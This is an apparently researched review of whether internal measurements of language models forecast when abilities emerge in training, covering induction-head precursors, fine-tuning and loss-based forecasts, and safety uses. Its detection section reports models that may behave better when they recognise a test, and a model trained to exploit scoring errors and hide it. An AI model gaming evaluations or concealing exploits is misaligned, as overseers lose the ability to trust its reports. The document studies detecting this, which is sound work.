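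The researchers then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint with the ability and pasted them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which suggests that the earlier checkpoint already had everything the ability required except these patterns. But in a copying task, a pattern that points to the right word comes close to supplying the answer. The researchers had also chosen these heads because pasting in their patterns helped most.

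A more general measurement may change earlier. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) calculated a measure related to RankMe for single heads in three models with about a billion active weights each. In one Pythia head, it rose from about 3 to 27 between 0.13 billion and 0.54 billion training tokens, but the head did not pass the test for an induction head until the checkpoint at 6.3 billion. In all ten induction heads Xu examined, the measure rose before the head passed the test, usually one or two checkpoints earlier.

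But Xu picked those ten heads from the finished models. Someone watching the run would have had to pick from all the heads, and the measure also rises in heads that later specialise in something else. Even the heads that copied early were a poor guide to the final circuit. In each model, the first and last sets of induction heads shared only about a third of their combined members. In one model, the two strongest early heads had almost completely lost the pattern by the end of training. The ability persisted while the parts that produced it changed, as one would expect if the stable thing is a large-scale variable and not a particular group of heads.

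Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation using batch size and the length of text the model sees at once predicts when induction heads will form, regardless of model size. Developers choose both inputs before training begins, so a forecaster can make this prediction before taking any internal measurements and may not need to look at heads at all.

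### Forecasts registered in advance

The equation gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) asked whether an internal precursor could explain the remaining differences between runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random starting point, and registered the analysis plan beforehand. A model counted as having the copying ability once its advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats, meaning it gave the right token about seven times the probability it otherwise would.

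The models reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor was a score for how strongly a first-layer head attended to the previous token. It passed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps before the ability emerged, or about 15% of the training time. The order in which the models passed the threshold almost perfectly matched the order in which they gained the ability, with a correlation of 0.977.

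A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, even though Howe had chosen the loss threshold in hindsight to give the rule its best chance. The loss changed as the transition happened, not well before it. The precursor improved less on a constant forecast. Predicting step 6,500 for every model would have been wrong by at most 900 steps, while the precursor narrowed the forecast to a window of 300 steps.

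Howe calibrated that window on half of the models and tested it on the other half. After that came three tests on runs that did not yet exist when Howe published the rule:

| Change from the original set-up | Registered before the runs? | Models that emerged inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| Different starting points only | plan, but not the final window | 15 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition in the text | yes | 10 of 10 |
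| New artificial language | yes | 9 of 10 |
| New learning rate, with a revised rule | yes | 5 of 5 |

The rule needed revision because the 975-step interval depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, made the interval 2.27 times as long. Howe noticed that the precursor nevertheless appeared about 84% of the way to emergence in 80 different runs. The revised rule therefore multiplies the time of the alarm by between 1.11 and 1.36, so an alarm at step 5,000 forecasts emergence between steps 5,550 and 6,800. That window is four times as wide as the original. Nobody has explained why the precursor appears about 84% of the way to emergence.

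A good precursor must also not appear when the ability will not follow. Howe trained models that could not learn to copy, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The precursor gave no false alarms in these models. Howe then designed a language in which the previous word helps to predict the next one even without copying. In ten models trained on text in this language with no repetition, the previous-token head formed anyway, so the precursor gave a false alarm in all ten.

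The best forecast combined the internal precursor with early signs of copying in the model's output. This combination removed the false alarms and gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice. The early signs were also unreliable on their own, since they sometimes appeared and then faded.

The precursor also came first in larger published models. Howe examined seven sets of checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of OLMo, another family of open models. Before testing the OLMo models, Howe registered that finding the ability before the precursor would count as a refutation. In OLMo-2, the previous-token head was present after 1 billion training tokens, when the ability was still absent. The ability first appeared in the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens, so the gap between the two is very uncertain.

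These are the strongest tests so far, and they go well beyond redescription. But they cover only one ability, and Howe kept the registrations in a personal public repository, not with a third party. Earlier researchers had also already identified the two kinds of head in models that could copy, so the forecasts use a known precursor to predict new runs of a familiar ability. They work because the network builds the mechanism in stages, and one part usually forms before the rest. This supports the view that internal mechanisms explain when abilities appear, but it does not test whether the mechanism is a simpler description that screens off the details, which Krakauer and colleagues require.

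### Changes without a named ability

To forecast an unfamiliar ability, researchers would have to notice an internal change first and then work out what it was for. Some methods are a step towards this. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, *Hidden breakthroughs in language model training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) reports that sudden improvements are common but that the average loss hides them. *Evolution of concepts in language model pre-training* (Ge and colleagues, 2025) follows features across checkpoints using sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

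Such methods would answer the objection that features are selected after the fact if an analyst found a new feature, predicted which ability it should support, and only then tested for that ability. Listing the features that change is only the first step, because thousands may change between two checkpoints, and an analyst who waits to see which abilities appear can probably find some feature that changed shortly before each one.

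Howe gives an example of a misleading unnamed signal. In earlier experiments on grokking, a measure that used no information about the task seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning on runs Howe had set aside for validation. In a registered follow-up, it raised alarms on networks that never learned to generalise. It had mostly been detecting which networks the experimenter had altered to change when grokking occurred.

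## Do internal measures improve capability forecasts and safety decisions?

Developers can forecast some abilities without looking inside a model, by extending trends in test scores, watching the training loss or experimenting on smaller models. To improve forecasts, internal measurements have to predict abilities better than these methods do.

### Fine-tuning smaller models

The hardest abilities to forecast are those on which every existing model scores at chance, because there is no trend to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues produced a trend by fine-tuning small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at an earlier stage of pretraining, the main phase of training on general text, and this happened earlier still when they received more examples.

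The researchers used the pretraining loss L to measure how far a model had come. They assumed that performance stays flat until the loss falls to some value E and then rises in a straight line:

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B.

The turning point E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, roughly as

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C.

They fitted these formulas to many fine-tuned checkpoints. They then reduced D to the few worked examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast the loss at which a model will begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

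Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to checkpoints with 3 billion weights and compared the forecasts with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion weights. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true turning point. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. The first checkpoint to beat chance on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, took 4.3 times as much computing power to train as the best checkpoint used for the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 1.9 and 2.3 for the other two benchmarks.

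These forecasts were made after the events had happened, and one of the GSM8K forecasts narrowly missed even though an earlier one had succeeded. The lead is also short, and Snell and colleagues contrast it with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for tasks on which its small models already did better than chance. But the method needs no theory of how the model does the task. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the forecaster looks only at test scores and loss.

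Snell and colleagues do not know why their fine-tuning method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change inside the model, or it might bring out an ability that is already there. Internal measurements could help decide between these explanations, even if they never improved forecasts.

### Forecasts from loss

Loss is an even more convenient guide, because developers already record it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that downstream performance plotted against loss fell on a single curve for all runs, even though they differed in model size and in how they stretched a limited supply of training text.

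That paper also dealt with tasks on which small models score near zero. For these, it measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer instead of whether the model produced it. This measure was still informative when accuracy was close to chance. For easier tasks, the paper plotted average accuracy over five benchmarks, which can hide irregularities in individual benchmarks.

Performance on individual tasks is much less predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39%. Performance on each of the others jumped, fell, rose before falling, varied erratically or showed no trend. On one question-answering task, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets seemed better.

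The 39% figure describes current practice and may not be a permanent limit. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and three showed clearly different trends. In one case, the second study had covered too narrow a range of losses to show the trend. Better experiments would presumably remove some of the irregularity.

Loss can also be a poor guide to task performance in specialised fields. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), loss fell steadily as the models grew, but performance varied widely between tasks. Other metrics recorded during training did not solve the problem on their own. The paper suggests testing checkpoints on a small set of examples from the task of interest, another method that does not require examining a model's internals.

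An internal measure could help most on irregular tasks, where loss fails to predict performance, but that failure doesn't show that an internal measure would succeed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers cannot yet tell whether new prediction methods will make emergent abilities easier to forecast.

### Direct comparisons

Howe provides the closest comparison. An internal precursor gave much earlier warning than a rule based on loss, but the two methods tied on rank correlation, the only measure of success Howe had registered. A rule that detects an ability only as it appears can rank the runs perfectly and still give no advance warning, so Howe recommends always reporting rank correlation and warning time together.

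The precursor also gave an earlier warning than the best loss threshold in four of five sets of published Pythia checkpoints. Weak early signs of copying in the output did not predict when the full ability would appear (correlation −0.03).

Other comparisons concern current performance. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a model's activations to predict which questions the model would answer correctly. Its average AUROC, the chance of ranking a success above a failure, was 0.79, against 0.58 for both a loss-based method and a linear probe. A probe this flexible may partly use the content of the questions to learn which ones are hard, so a network given only the questions would be a useful additional baseline.

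The more general measure RankMe again changed in advance only for hard tasks in Billa's *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026).

No published study appears to have compared an internal measure with fine-tuning as ways to forecast the same abilities. This gap matters because fine-tuning is the strongest alternative when every model still scores at chance.

### Predicting failures from angles

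Internal measurements can also help predict what a finished model will get wrong. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that combine two facts, such as "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?" It uses only questions for which the model knows both facts separately (here, that George Orwell wrote *1984* and the year he was born), so any mistake on the full question is a failure to combine them.

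Their explanation is that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of them must point in similar directions. When a question requires two such features at once, later layers may confuse them. For two features with directions a₁ and a₂, the measure of interference is

½ |cos(a₁, a₂)|.

The value is 0 when the directions are at right angles, 0.25 when they are 60 degrees apart and 0.5 when they coincide. The researchers obtained each direction by running the model on one of the simple questions, so they could rank the combined questions by risk without running the model on them.

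The researchers scored the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when real failures are concentrated near the top of the list. Llama-3.2-3B failed on 78.4% of the combined questions, so a random order would score about 0.784. The ranking by interference scored 0.873. Interference also scored above the failure rate in all ten languages when they used it to predict which facts the model could recall in English but not in another language.

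Activations from similar kinds of prompt cluster together, and these results depended on subtracting each cluster's average before measuring the angles. Without this step, the score fell to 0.778, slightly worse than a random order. The step is reasonable because higher interference went with more failures inside the clusters even before the correction. But the researchers identified the clusters by looking at plots of the activations, so another analyst might draw them differently. They also used results from a 10% sample to choose which layer to read, so the method still requires some testing.

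The failure rate is a weak baseline for the language models, because a forecaster could instead ask a few questions of each type and assume that the others of that type are equally hard. Lu and colleagues compared interference with stronger baselines in small transformers trained on an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". In 11 of 13 settings, interference correlated more strongly with errors than either word frequency or how often the words occurred together, though all the correlations were fairly weak.

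They also trained many networks on identical data from different random starting points and kept 75 that made enough errors to study. If the angles captured something particular to each network, its own ranking should have predicted its errors better than the rankings from the other 74. When they ordered all 75 rankings from worst to best at predicting a network's errors, the network's own ranking came 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance. The difference is statistically reliable but small. Most of the useful information was apparently common to all networks trained on the same data, and a forecaster might be able to get it more easily from the data.

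Still, Lu and colleagues measured the angles on simple questions and used them to predict mistakes on different questions, so the measure does more than redescribe known scores. It does not predict when a new ability will appear.

### Detecting what is already there

Safety policies often use capability thresholds, under which a developer must take extra precautions once a model has a specified ability. Developers could use internal measurements to detect an ability that a model already has, predict that one is about to appear, or support a claim that one is absent, and each use needs different evidence.

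Detection is the most developed use of internal measures. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to examine its Claude models before release. The tool consists of two copies of the model under study. One receives an activation and describes it in ordinary language. The other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, assuming that a description that allows a good reconstruction must contain much of the same information. The trained tools accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

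The researchers used it to look for signs that a model represents a conversation as a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. They examined 50 tokens from each of many conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. In ordinary coding sessions, the tool flagged 2 of 50 conversations, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned being tested.

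Nobody can directly observe whether a model represents a conversation as a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should make this more or less likely. The tool flagged more conversations when the researchers added an activation pattern associated with being tested, and fewer when they subtracted it. Rewriting the test questions to look more like real requests also tended to reduce the number of flagged conversations, though several of these differences were small enough to be noise.

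Their strongest comparison used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in an automatic scoring system and to hide this. An AI agent had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour. Agents that could talk to the model and use the new tool sometimes succeeded without seeing any training data, which the researchers had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But when agents could search the pretraining text, which contained planted documents about the scoring errors, a simple search worked well and the new tool added nothing.

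A developer could also ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that the question might lead the model to draw new conclusions, and that the model might not answer honestly. These are good reasons to want an internal method, but they don't replace a measured comparison of the two methods.

The descriptions also contain many false details, so the researchers rely on themes that recur across several tokens and check them by other means. They acknowledge the tool does not reveal the algorithms a model uses. Its success therefore supports looking inside models, but it is not evidence of emergence as Krakauer and colleagues define it.

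### Warning of an ability that is about to appear

A warning sign can be accurate in the laboratory and still give mostly false alarms in use. Suppose a developer monitors 2,000 possible abilities, 100 (5%) of which are about to appear. If the warning sign detects 90% of these and gives a false alarm for 20% of the rest, it will produce 90 correct alarms and 380 false ones, so only about 19% of its alarms (90 of 470) will be correct.

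The table shows the effect of improving this invented warning sign in different ways.

| Warning sign | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 380 | 19% |
| Catches every case | 100 | 380 | 21% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 5% | 90 | 95 | 49% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 1% | 90 | 19 | 83% |
| Requires a second, independent sign of the same quality | 81 | 76 | 52% |

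When few abilities are about to appear, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few cases. The bottom row shows how an internal measure could be valuable even if it is no better than a behavioural one. Requiring a positive result on both removes most of the false alarms if the two measures make different mistakes, but adds nothing if they make the same ones.

Whether 19% is good enough depends on what the developer does after an alarm. If she runs extra tests, she can examine 470 abilities instead of 2,000 and still find 90 of the 100 that matter. But if she halts an expensive training run whenever there is an alarm, about four in five halts will be for false alarms.

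The error rates are hard to estimate. Howe's best forecast gave no false alarms in 33 runs that could not develop the ability, but a method with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. Howe would need about 300 such runs without a false alarm to rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence. Developers of the largest models usually have only one run of each model and no comparable run in which the model cannot learn the ability.

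Error rates can also change when developers alter the training method. In Howe's experiments on grokking, one forecaster gave a median of 10,400 steps' notice with few false alarms on familiar kinds of run. It gave far less notice when the training method changed, because the change disrupted the measurements that had kept false alarms low.

### Claiming that an ability is absent

Failing to find a structure is weak evidence that an ability is absent unless we know how often the search succeeds. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the search produces no false positives. If the search finds 90% of such abilities, an empty result lowers the chance to about 2%. If it finds only 10%, the chance is still about 18%. For an unfamiliar ability, nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth.

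A search using Natural Language Autoencoders can easily miss something. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the tool to the deliberately misaligned model. Descriptions from just before the middle layer mentioned the scoring errors the model was exploiting, but those from a layer two-thirds of the way through named some of its odd habits and not the underlying cause. In another evaluation, the tool detected test awareness less often than the model openly stated it, partly because the 50 sampled tokens usually did not come from the relevant sentence. Some information may also be in a form the tool cannot put into words.

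The choice of maps makes the problem worse, because linear maps can miss a structure and tests that use very flexible maps will rarely show that one is absent. Ruling out one circuit also doesn't rule out the ability, because another circuit may produce it.

Developers can estimate how often a search succeeds by planting abilities in test models and asking analysts who don't know about them to look. An empty result is more informative with this estimate than without it, but a planted ability may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training.

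Fine-tuning is a behavioural way to check whether a model lacks an ability. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred examples were often enough to lift a model above chance, so a model with a low test score may need only a little fine-tuning to show the ability. If a determined attempt to fine-tune the model also fails, the evidence that it lacks the ability is stronger but still not conclusive, because fine-tuning may work less well for abilities that combine many different skills.

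### A fair test

A test of whether internal measures improve forecasts could go as follows.

1. Choose a varied list of abilities on which current models score at chance, including some that may never appear. Set an absolute standard for success, such as 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row. Howe adopted absolute standards after a rule based on half of each run's best score had failed twice.
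2. Fix the checkpoint at which forecasters must commit themselves and the date by which an ability must appear to count.
3. Develop the internal measure on separate training runs, then freeze it. The record should state the layers, the permitted maps, the scores for simplicity, prediction and use, their thresholds, and any corrections such as subtracting cluster averages.
4. Build behavioural forecasts from the same runs with the same computing budget. They should use loss, test scores with partial credit, fine-tuning, the difficulty of each task and the training settings.
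5. Apply the frozen internal measure to untrained networks of the same design, as a baseline.
6. Plan several new runs that differ only in their random starting points, since Baherwani and colleagues found large differences between such runs. Add runs that cannot learn the ability, including some in which the supposed precursor is useful for another purpose.
7. Register every forecast with a third party before the new runs begin to show the abilities. Each should give a probability that the ability will appear by the deadline and a range of likely dates.
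8. Score the forecasts once, reporting accuracy, notice and false alarms.

The Brier score is a suitable measure for the probabilities. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If an ability appears, a forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. The most important comparison is between the best behavioural forecast and the same forecast with the internal measure added. The internal measure contributes something if it lowers the average score, say from 0.15 to 0.10, but is redundant if the score stays at 0.15, however accurate the measure may be alone.

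Even a clear improvement in forecasts would show only that internal measures are useful. To test an internal-structure definition, researchers should also compare forecasts from the simple representation with forecasts that add the raw activations. If the representation screens off the details, adding the raw activations should not improve the forecast.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also compared ways to predict which indirect object identification prompts GPT-2 small would get wrong. The 768 raw activations gave an AUROC of 0.929. All 24,576 features of a sparse autoencoder gave 0.933, but the ten features that best separated failures from successes gave only 0.837. The features made the prediction easier to interpret, but the ten alone left out information that the raw activations contained.
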